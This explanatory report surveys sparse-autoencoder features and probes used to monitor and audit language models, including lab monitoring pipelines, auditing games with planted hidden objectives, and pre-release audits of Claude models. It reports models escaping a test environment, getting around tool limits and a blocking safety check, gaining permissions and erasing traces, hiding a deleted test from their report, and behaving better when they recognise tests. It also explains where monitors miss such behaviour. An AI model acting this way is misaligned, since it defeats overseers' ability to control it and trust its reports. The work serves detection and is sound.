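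SAEs did best where the labels were wrong. A standard dataset marks English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and one latent in a million-latent dictionary seemed to fire on ungrammatical ones. Many of the sentences where it differed from the dataset really were ungrammatical. Three language models then labelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from the dataset's on 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was much more accurate than logistic regression, probably in part because it has almost nothing to adjust and so can't be fitted to the dataset's mistakes. Logistic regression could also reveal that the labels were bad, since many of the sentences where it differed from the dataset were mislabelled too.

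### Anthropic's biology classifiers and the choice of baseline

The main result in favour of SAEs comes from *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, published in October 2024 by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. They reported that classifiers built on SAE features slightly outperformed those built on raw activations at detecting misuse of biology. They max-pooled each feature over the whole prompt, so the classifier could respond to a clue anywhere in it.

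For the comparison, they max-pooled the raw activations in the same way, but this method suits latents much better. A latent's highest value shows how strongly its pattern appeared somewhere in the prompt, whereas the individual numbers in an activation vector have no such meaning. Taking the highest value of each number separately combines values from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed. Kantamneni and colleagues found that raw activations pooled this way worked poorly.

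They built a stronger baseline, an attention probe, which learns which tokens to read as well as what to look for:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{\,q \cdot x_u}}$$

The direction $v$ measures the concept in each token's activation $x_t$. The direction $q$ determines that token's weight $a_t$, and the weights add up to 1. Training fits both directions to the labelled prompts.

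SAE probes that read only the last token beat ordinary probes 2.2% of the time. On 60 of the datasets, max-pooled SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. That fell to 8.7% when both sides could use either pooled or last-token versions and the ordinary side also had attention probes. Much of the apparent advantage of SAE features therefore came from pooling, which doesn't require an SAE.

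Anthropic's result could still be right, because Kantamneni and colleagues did not have its biology dataset, which could be one of the minority on which SAE features win. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also found that max-pooled SAE features beat probes on raw activations. It then improved the raw probes by giving the model a prompt about the task before reading its activations. This helped most when training data was scarce or the test text differed from the training text, the conditions in which SAEs were expected to do better. Prompting requires some extra computation, but no dictionary.

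DeepMind found that max-pooling helped only slightly in detecting harmful intent. Its researchers suspect that Gemma gathers this information at the marker that ends the user's turn, so a probe that reads only that position misses little. Signs of biology misuse may be spread across more tokens. How a detector combines tokens can matter as much as whether it uses an SAE, and the right choice depends on the concept.

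In October 2025, Goodfire announced that Rakuten, a Japanese online retail and services group, was using SAE probes in production to detect personal data such as names and addresses. The deployment shows that classifiers built on SAE features can be reliable and cheap enough for a live service. Showing that the features deserve credit for this would require comparing them with an attention probe trained on the same examples. Outperforming a language model that reads every message is weaker evidence, because almost any probe costs far less to run, and one trained for the task may also be more accurate than a general-purpose model.

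### Probes at the frontier labs

AI developers now use probes to monitor their most capable models. Anthropic uses them as guardrails that can flag problems before an answer reaches the user, as Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026). The article mainly covers Goodfire's use of probes as training rewards.

The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) summarises Anthropic's system, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a slower, more accurate second stage. The complete system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's flags end in a refusal. This is acceptable because a false alarm at the first stage uses only a little computing time. The system needs a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier classifier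 that read whole exchanges. In 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on almost any harmful request.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to monitor its own models for misbehaviour. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0", followed by a model that reviews flagged cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation and human responders. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the company tunes the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms.

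OpenAI expanded the system after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded incident with its current monitors running, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, it detected a real escape during training within 15 minutes. Both results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the probes contributed.

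Probes, like features, fail when real traffic differs from their training data. The January newsletter reports that Google DeepMind tested probes trained on short texts against attacks hidden in long ones. Probes that average over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks, because averaging dilutes a short signal. If 20 tokens each score 4 and the rest score 0, the average is 2 in a text of 40 tokens but 0.004 in a text of 20,000. DeepMind addressed this with a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of a weighted average.

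### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitor and the problem of false alarms

Goodfire once sold access to named features, but its recent monitoring work uses probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) looks for a sign of reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task without doing what its designers wanted. For example, an agent might copy an answer from memory after being told to solve the problem itself.

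The researchers wrote simple synthetic examples of code and used difference-in-means to find a direction in the model's activations. Then they checked what the direction represented by finding the internet text that activated it most. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. Neither passage resembles the synthetic code, so the direction seems to represent something broader than a coding pattern.

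Catalogue builders use the same kind of check to name latents, and it can't reveal missed cases in either use. Goodfire also reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when reading the agent's written reasoning.

In October 2026, Goodfire made a reward-hacking monitor available on Baseten, a platform that runs AI models for other companies. How useful such a monitor is depends heavily on how common hacking is. Suppose, purely as an example, that a monitor catches 94% of hacks and raises false alarms on 8.7% of honest runs. If 1% of runs involve a hack, then the share of alerts that are correct is

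$$\frac{0.94 \times 0.01}{0.94 \times 0.01 + 0.087 \times 0.99} \approx 0.098$$

or about 10%. The table applies the same assumed rates to 10,000 runs.

| Runs with a hack | Hacks caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 | 861 | 10% |
| 10% | 940 | 783 | 55% |
| 50% | 4,700 | 435 | 92% |

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs when it tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. If hacking is that common in a customer's own runs, most alerts from a monitor with these assumed rates will be correct. In ordinary use, where hacks may be much rarer, nine out of ten alerts could be false. If only 1% of runs involve a hack, a monitor that catches 94% of those runs could flag just under 1% of honest runs at most for half of its alerts to be correct. A customer could still send the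 alerts to a second stage, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but should not stop an agent automatically after a single alert.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it measures how often a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It stays the same whether positives make up half of the data or one case in a thousand. Before using a detector, a buyer needs to know its detection and false-alarm rates at the threshold they plan to use, and roughly how common the behaviour is in their traffic.

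### Labelled examples in place of a dictionary

A linear probe avoids most of the problems described in earlier sections because it uses no dictionary. Its developer doesn't have to choose a width or sparsity, and no other latent can absorb part of the concept. The developer still has to choose a layer and a way to combine tokens.

The labelled examples determine what a probe detects. DeepMind labelled prompts by what the user wanted. If it had labelled them by whether Gemma refused, every successful jailbreak would have switched labels, and the probe might have learned to predict refusals. In some of the runs that Goodfire counts as reward hacking, the model recognises that it is in an evaluation or reasons about hidden tests. Counting only copied answers would give a lower rate of reward hacking and produce a different probe.

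A probe's direction is therefore no more canonical than a latent, since another team using different examples would find a somewhat different direction. But the probe's definition is easier to check and change. Anyone with the labelled examples can see what counted as harmful, look for missing cases such as other languages or long texts, add them and retrain the probe in minutes. To make an SAE latent cover a missing case, a developer would have to either retrain the dictionary, which might not produce that latent again, or combine the latent with others, which also requires labelled examples.

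The larger cost is that developers can train a probe only for a concept they have already thought of. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still studying whether its probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. In the meantime, the company also sends a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag to the next layer. If the probes miss some new kind of misbehaviour entirely, a single instance has only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewing model. With 50 independent instances, the chance that at least one gets there is

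$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

Random sampling can find new problems that recur but will probably miss one that happens only once. Because an SAE is trained without labels, researchers still use named features to look for problems that nobody has defined in advance.

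## Auditing a model with named features

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model, and the auditor often doesn't know in advance what that behaviour looks like. With named features, the auditor can start from the features that are active in the model and work out what they might mean. Anthropic has done this for several Claude models. Researchers have also tried it on models in which they had planted a behaviour, so that they could check the auditor's answer.

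### From a concept to a finding

An audit with a feature catalogue usually has six steps:

1. Choose the concepts to look for, such as deception or awareness of being tested.
2. Find latents that match them. The auditor can search the labels, but it is safer to write pairs of texts that differ only in the concept and pick the latents that best separate them.
3. Run the latents over transcripts, which are records of conversations or of an agent's work, and flag those on which a latent fires unusually strongly.
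4. Read the flagged transcripts and discard those in which the latent fired for a dull reason, such as a news story about fraud.
5. Test the suspected cause by turning the latent up or down and comparing the effect with that of unrelated latents.
6. Report the result, including how many transcripts the latents flagged and how many of those the auditor dismissed.

The auditor can also start without a list, by comparing two versions of a model and looking at the features whose activity changed most. Researchers call this model diffing. It can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, if the dictionary has a latent for it.

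From step 4 onwards, the auditor sees only the transcripts that the latents flagged. If a "deception" latent stays off during securities fraud because a narrower latent has absorbed those cases, the auditor will miss them, however carefully they read. Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts would give some idea of how much the latents miss.

### Models with planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In the best-known example, published in March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective from anyone who asked. Three of the four human teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

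SAEs at first seemed to be the best technique for this task. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which searches text by meaning instead of exact wording, had turned out to be a good alternative. Marks took this as evidence that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised, and thought it counted against interpretability in general more than against SAEs. But semantic search requires the training data, so an outside auditor who has only the model's weights can train an SAE but can't use semantic search.

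Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the auditor instead of people, and 56 target models instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering every user, inventing citations on AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. Many of the resulting models disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. The milder method trained the model on example answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the harsher one also penalised answers that did.

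The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it wrote ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target and tool.

The SAE tool used Goodfire's dictionary for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. It ran 50 general questions through the target and listed the 50 most active features at each token. These lists were too long and noisy for the investigator to use, so a language model discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme.

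With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of target. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% and needed no access to the model's internals. It used an auxiliary model to write many varied passages, which the target continued as plain text instead of as a chat.

Features did help in one case. Some targets expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one of these targets, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias showed. This is how a feature catalogue should work in an audit, but other tools did better on the same target. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs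 with a tool that describes activations in sentences, and in 15 with each of two tools that generated varied prompts.

In another case, the investigator failed even though the features were relevant. The target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for cheating. A more capable investigator might have connected the feature to the cheating, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to narrow this gap.

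The choice of questions probably also mattered. A behaviour that depends on a particular context may not show up on 50 general questions, whatever the dictionary contains. One target gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that read or changed the target's internals exposed this. When the investigator could have the target write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

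The benchmark used a single dictionary, which Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model, so we can't tell whether a wider dictionary, or one trained on the altered models, would have provided better leads. The targets are also unusual. Narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think this may make the targets easier to audit than a model whose faults developed gradually. Even so, the result bears on a participant's doubt, in the discussion with Marks, about whether SAEs suggest hypotheses any better than methods that don't need access to the model's internals or expensive training beforehand. On these targets, SAEs did worse than the best of those methods.

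### What changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Model diffing suits a developer, who has every intermediate version of a model. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Their paper, *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, traces the effect to latents that represent personas, or kinds of character. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the work as a case of SAEs exposing features linked to problematic behaviour.

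Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety testing report released with the model, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and checked that the SAE worked about equally well on other saved versions. The company then measured how much each feature's average activity changed between an early version and the final one.

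The company made this comparison on several sets of prompts. Some were honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The feature whose activity rose most on one set of honeypots was labelled "fake or suspicious content". Anthropic measured activity for that set on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being in a test could not have caused the rise. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety also rose sharply on some of the tests. There was little change on ordinary documents.

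A persona feature also became less active on the honeypots. This feature is active on the outputs of "mystical", often harmful AI characters, and Anthropic interpreted the drop as a sign that the model had become better aligned.

The method found these features without a prior list of concepts, but people still had to pick them out of long rankings. The ten features that rose most on the first set of honeypots also included ones for word fragments and for colons in structured data. On a test about financial crimes, the feature that rose most was for sexual roleplay, and Anthropic did not include it in the experiments that followed. Language models wrote most of the labels, but people wrote the labels of the four features that Anthropic chose to study. One of those four has the index number 1,016,802, so the dictionary has more than a million latents, and a narrower dictionary might have combined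 several of these latents into one.

### Suppressing the model's sense of a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a honeypot looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved when it did so. To find out whether it would behave as well if it thought the situation was real, Anthropic steered it away from 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE features, including the four that had risen. The other four were differences between the model's activations on paired sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

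| Test | Model says it is a test | Misaligned, normally | Misaligned, with a direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

All 14 directions made the model mention testing less often on the synthetic honeypots, but only some led to misbehaviour. As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength. Suppressing them had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned testing and never led to misbehaviour. The strength of the disturbance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the other features' effects.

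The control leaves other explanations open. Anthropic matched the random features in strength to the SAE features but not to the sentence-pair directions, whose strengths varied. Random features are also mostly about unrelated topics, so they can't show whether a chosen feature does something besides representing tests. The "fake or suspicious content" feature promotes the word "fraud" as well as "fake". Suppressing it might make the model more likely to go along with fraud without changing whether the model represents the situation as a test. A stronger control would suppress features for fraud or suspicion that are unrelated to tests.

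Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might mix awareness of a test with ethical behaviour, but thinks this is unlikely based on the features' examples. One transcript supports the company's view. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model used private data it had been told not to touch and wrote that this broke the rules, so in that case it had noticed the wrongdoing. In another transcript, with a sentence-pair direction suppressed, the model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual in normal misbehaviour on these prompts. Anthropic suggests that the steering might simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

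The sample is also too small to establish that Sonnet 4.5, with its representations of being tested suppressed, was safer than Claude Sonnet 4. Nine misaligned actions in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%. Taking the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect, and Anthropic had adjusted the steering strength by hand to make effects as visible as possible without garbling the output. The synthetic honeypots also closely resembled prompts Anthropic had used in training, so good behaviour on them may partly reflect that training.

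Anthropic then looked for the same relationship without steering. It sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypot prompts from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the four features predicted which ones were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly. This suggests that the features play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour but explain little of the variation. Both experiments fit Anthropic's conclusion that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. This matters for an audit because honeypots may underestimate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

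### A misleading lead in Claude Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment using only directions from pairs of prompts. It used a better-matched control, built from neutral pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Anthropic now used SAE features in other parts of the audit, which its *System Card* (2026) describes.

The clearest example comes from a test in which a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was lying about the result.

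The company traced the answer with an attribution graph, which maps how features at one point in a computation influence later features and the output. The graph showed that the tool's result favoured 492, while an answer the model had already worked out when it read the question favoured 491. The model answered 491. Anthropic found no intention to deceive in this computation.

The deception features were still informative. They fired after the model had written 491, and two other methods gave similar results. Descriptions of the model's activations at that point mentioned a deceptive response, and when Anthropic had the model continue the conversation as the user, that simulated user doubted the number. The company concluded that the model made the substitution without intending to deceive and then recognised it as misleading. An auditor would have got the cause wrong by relying only on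 the features, and would have missed the later recognition by relying only on the graph.

In another investigation, an early version of the model answered some English messages in other languages. It replied in Russian to a message about drinking vodka at three in the morning. A feature for Russia had become active within the first few words of the message, well before the model replied. Here the feature had an obvious meaning, and a separate description of the activations agreed with it.

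Features for emotions are harder to interpret. During training, the model sometimes went back and forth between two answers in apparent distress, often because the training process had rewarded a wrong answer. A feature for panic and anxiety was active in these episodes. Anthropic estimates that the feature fired in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, excluding spurious cases, but many of those episodes were long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress. Either the feature detects something the text doesn't show or its label is too narrow, and the percentage is consistent with both.

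Anthropic found nothing it considered particularly concerning when it used model diffing on Opus 4.6. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy rose on tests of honesty, as the company had intended. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content also rose across many kinds of evaluation, although Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 for spiritual behaviour in conversations. The two comparisons involve different versions and don't contradict each other, but a feature can rise without an increase in the behaviour its label describes.

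### Scanning the training of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes Anthropic's most systematic use of named features up to that point. Anthropic had used a similar method on a fraction of Opus 4.6's training transcripts, and now applied it on a larger scale.

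Anthropic started with a list of concepts that included reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. For each concept, an automated process built pairs of contrasting texts and found SAE features that matched it, so the audit did not rely on the catalogue's labels alone. During the audit, researchers also added features that had stood out when they read individual transcripts.

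The pipeline then sampled transcripts from post-training at intervals and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if any of these values was in the top 1% relative to a reference set of transcripts. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction. After a further filter for notable behaviour, people read the most concerning groups.

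A threshold in the 99th percentile sounds strict, but its effect depends on how many features the auditor monitors. If $m$ features fire independently and each flags 1% of ordinary transcripts, the share that at least one feature flags is

$$1 - 0.99^m$$

With 50 features, this is about 39%. Related features tend to fire together, which lowers the figure, but the pipeline clearly needs automated sorting before anyone reads. That sorting can also lose real cases, because no person will see a real deception that Claude mistakes for fiction.

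A longer transcript also has more chances to reach a high maximum. If 1% of transcripts of a given length exceed the threshold, then about 10% of transcripts ten times as long will exceed it, assuming the firings are independent. The threshold is therefore fairest when the reference transcripts are similar in length to the one being audited.

A percentile threshold also depends on what is normal in the reference set. If a feature fires strongly on 5% of those transcripts because the model often behaves that way, the threshold will flag only about the strongest fifth of similar cases and miss the rest. The method is therefore better at finding unusual events than bad behaviour that is already common.

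### What the flagged transcripts contained

In one episode, the model had to change some code, which involved deleting files. Because of a bug in the training task, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it considered doing this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Emptying the files was a valid solution to the task.

Anthropic was concerned that if the model treats the missing tool as an implied restriction, internally represents getting round it as wrong, and is still rewarded, it might learn to ignore restrictions more generally. The feature was useful because a reader who saw only a successful solution might have passed over the transcript. Its activation alone does not show that the model felt guilty, or even that it judged the action wrong, since the feature might also respond to awkward workarounds or to apologies for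 a failed step. Suppressing the feature in this episode, or testing it on harmless workarounds, would help to separate these readings. The bug was there whatever the feature represents, and a developer can fix it.

Other flagged episodes showed more obvious misconduct. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model looked for, and eventually found, information about how its task would be graded. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security fired while it got around a limit on the tools it was supposed to use.

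Anthropic also applied the features to transcripts that it already knew contained a problem. In one, the model searched for credentials that its user had not given it. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active throughout, along with features for persisting after failure. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model represented its actions as risky, but saw no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong. The guilt feature calls for similar caution, since a reader who relied on its label alone would mistake a sign of difficulty for a moral judgement.

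In another transcript, an automated safety check blocked something the model had written, and the model planned a workaround. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text of the plan mentioned none of them. The safety check caught the workaround too, and the model then stopped and wrote a clean script. A second tool, which describes activations in sentences, produced a more innocent description of the same plan.

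In two rare cases, earlier versions of the model covered up what they had done. In one, the model gained permissions it was not supposed to have and then removed the traces. In the other, it came across the answer to its task by accident, submitted it, and adjusted its stated uncertainty to make the answer look less suspicious. Features for manipulation, concealment or avoiding suspicion were active during both. The model had also described its method as "sneaky" in the first case and discussed how to look plausible in the second, so a careful reader could have found these problems without features.

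### Looking for causes in Mythos Preview

For destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user wanted to keep, Anthropic went on to step 5. It cut real transcripts off just before the action and had the model continue them many times, with different directions turned up or down. The directions were SAE features, emotion vectors and persona vectors. Anthropic built the emotion vectors from stories about characters with a given feeling, and the persona vectors from the model's activations when told to act with different personalities.

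Three groups of directions, all emotion or persona vectors, had reliable effects. Vectors for calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did personas such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". The groups the company lists as reliable do not include the SAE features it had expected to matter based on their interpretations. In separate experiments, turning up features for wrongdoing sometimes reduced the behaviour, so their labels did not reliably predict the direction of the effect.

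Anthropic also tried to explain why some kinds of misconduct became more common during post-training. Features were of limited use, partly because their effects on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases, the company found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the misconduct, which turned up examples that had directly rewarded it. Similarly, semantic search did well in the hidden-objective game. Developers with access to the training data should probably search it as soon as a feature gives them an idea of what to look for.

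Features add more when a model's text reveals little, which may become more common. For GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, OpenAI monitors the complete record of the model's work, including its written reasoning, during internal development and deployment. It has also extended misalignment monitoring to all external uses in which the model operates tools. It reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor could use internal signals to choose which of these records to read more closely, but extra signals can also distract. In AuditBench, tools that read or changed internals lowered the investigator's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average on the models trained hardest not to confess.

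### Features as leads and as an inventory

Most of these audits use features to suggest hypotheses. An incomplete dictionary is acceptable for this purpose, because a false lead wastes some time and a missing latent leaves the auditor no worse off than before. The deception features in Opus 4.6 prompted a useful investigation even though the first interpretation of them was wrong.

Enumerative safety, the more ambitious plan of making a model safe by listing everything inside it, needs an exhaustive and accurate catalogue. Marks argued that if interpretability will be useful at all, a vague and approximate version of it should already be useful. Marks also attributed only about 35% of the field's expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated.

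Anthropic doesn't claim to have a complete inventory of features in any of its three audits, but some of its inferences rest on features that did not appear. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, no features for deception or secrecy turned up among those that changed during training. Anthropic counted this as part of its evidence against strategic deception, and warned that the experiments were "far from airtight". The method would have had trouble finding such a feature because it ranked features by their average change over all tokens. Deception might involve only a few tokens, so averaging would dilute the signal, as it did in DeepMind's probes for long texts. A punctuation feature that fires everywhere can have a much larger average change.

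Anthropic made a similar inference in the case of Mythos Preview's accidentally discovered answer. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search that revealed the answer, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the discovery was a real accident. The model was working on an unrelated problem at the time, which also suggests an accident. But the lack of active features supports that explanation only if those features are usually active when a model searches for an answer deliberately. To find out, an auditor would need to collect deliberate searches and measure how often the features are active on them.

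If that share were 60%, the features would miss two in five deliberate searches, so inactive features in a single episode would be weak evidence. Inactive features across five episodes would be much stronger evidence if the misses were independent, since the chance of missing all five would be about 1%. But misses caused by absorption aren't independent. A latent that stays off for one kind of deception will stay off every time that kind occurs, so scanning more transcripts of the same kind would add almost no evidence.

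## Checking whether an audit finding survives a different dictionary

Repeating the audit with a different dictionary might reveal deception that the first audit missed because of absorption, since another SAE may divide the concept differently. It would also test the findings the first audit reported. Some of these would hold whatever the new dictionary contained, but others could reverse.

### Five statements from one audit

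*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that different claims about features need different tests and controls. For example, a feature can be useful in a classifier without matching any computation the model performs. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims. The weakest is that some decoder can read a feature from the activations better than chance. The strongest is that a feature-based account predicts the model's behaviour in cases the account was not fitted to.

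An auditor also needs to know how much each statement depends on the dictionary. Suppose a latent labelled "concealment" fired while an agent deleted a log file. The table lists five statements an auditor might make about this case, from least to most dependent on the dictionary.

| Statement | What it assumes about the dictionary | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| "This latent fired here" | Nothing about other dictionaries | A recording error |
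| "The model represented concealment" | The label fits this latent on this kind of text | Evidence that the latent responds to something else, such as any deletion |
| "This representation caused the deletion" | The label fits, and the latent's direction contains little else that affects the action | An equal effect from the part of the direction unrelated to concealment |
| "No feature for concealment fired" | Latents exist for every kind of concealment, the auditor found them all, and they fire when they should | One active latent that the auditor missed, or one kind of concealment without a latent |
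| "We examined all relevant features" | Every concept that matters has a latent, including those nobody thought of | One relevant concept without a latent |

"This latent fired here" is a weak claim that stays true even if a retrained SAE has no such latent. An auditor can support the next two statements with a single latent and test both without an SAE. A second dictionary without a "concealment" latent wouldn't refute them, since several of its latents together might carry the same information.

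The last two statements are the easiest to overturn because they cover everything the auditor didn't see, so one counterexample is enough. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and left the deletion out of its final report. The instructions had mentioned a reward, but the model never wrote about grading.

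Anthropic also ran its activation verbalizer, which describes activations in sentences. On about 10% of the tokens, its descriptions referred to a grader, with phrases such as "grading will check this". The SAE had active features for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature.

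No feature for grader awareness fired, but the model was probably aware of the grader anyway. Verbalizers can invent details, though, and Anthropic did not test whether this awareness affected the deletion. Its inference about the accidentally discovered answer could be wrong in the same way, because an SAE's output looks the same whether the model has no such thought or the dictionary has no latent for it. In the grader episode, Anthropic noticed the gap only because another tool gave a different result.

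Adding dictionaries narrows such gaps but may never close them. When Paulo and Belrose compared up to nine seeds, the share of latents that appeared in only one SAE fell as they added seeds, but seemed to level off above zero.

### What splitting does to a threshold

In an invented example, an auditor monitors transcripts for concealment with one latent. The auditor sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of ordinary transcripts, as in the Mythos Preview pipeline, so the latent flags 1% of them by design. In a wider dictionary, the latent has split into three, for log tampering, hidden files and misleading reports. If each has its own 99th-percentile threshold and they fire independently on ordinary transcripts, the share that at least one of them flags is

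$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 2.97\%$$

Suppose the log-tampering latent covers 40% of concealment cases. An auditor who watches only this latent can detect at most 40% of cases, even if the latent never misses tampering. The table compares the options for 10,000 ordinary transcripts and 100 with concealment, assuming that the broad latent covers every case and that the three narrow ones together do too.

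| Latents watched | False alarms | Most cases it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| One broad latent | 100 | 100 |
| All three narrow latents | 297 | 100 |
| Log-tampering latent only | 100 | 40 |

An audit report could describe all three options as "monitoring for concealment at the 99th percentile". The false-alarm rate for the three latents would be 1% if they always fired together and 3% if no two ever did. To bring it back to 1% when they fire independently, the auditor would have to raise each threshold to about the 99.67th percentile, which would miss some weaker cases.

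An auditor could easily end up with only the log-tampering latent. If most of the contrasting texts used to find a concealment latent are about logs, the log-tampering latent will separate them best. Its score on those texts could be nearly perfect, and the auditor would then have no reason to look for the other two latents.

The same numbers show why a silent latent is weaker evidence than an active one. Suppose 10% of a batch of transcripts involve concealment, and the auditor watches only the log-tampering latent. If it flags a transcript, the probability of concealment is

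$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 82\%$$

If it stays below its threshold, the probability is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 6\%$$

A flag raises the probability from 10% to 82%, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to 6%. If all three latents together caught 90% of cases, the probability would fall to about 1% when none of them raised a flag.

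### A checking procedure

An auditor can test a finding in five steps:

1. Write down the exact statement and the results that would count against it. For example, the auditor might agree to withdraw "the model represented concealment" if latents from a second dictionary flag fewer than half of the same transcripts, or if a probe ranks those transcripts no higher than ordinary ones.
2. Repeat the audit with a dictionary of another width, and separately with one of the same width and another seed. Choose the latents afresh from the same contrasting texts. Searching only for the old latent's nearest neighbour could miss a split.
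3. Group the latents that respond to the concept in each dictionary, set one threshold for the whole group, and compare the groups.
4. Score the same transcripts with a linear probe and with a contrastive vector, a difference-in-means direction built from matched texts with and without the concept.
5. Suppress and amplify each direction at several strengths, with unrelated directions of equal strength as controls, and measure how often the model takes the action.

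| Check | Main cost | What agreement does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Another width or seed | Little if a suitable dictionary is public, otherwise a new training run | That the label is right or the list complete, since both SAEs may share a layer, training text and blind spots |
| Grouped latents | Deciding which latents belong, and more false alarms as the group grows | That the group covers every kind of case |
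| Linear probe | Labelled examples, including unusual cases | That the model uses what the probe reads |
| Contrastive vector | Carefully matched texts | That the texts differ only in the concept |
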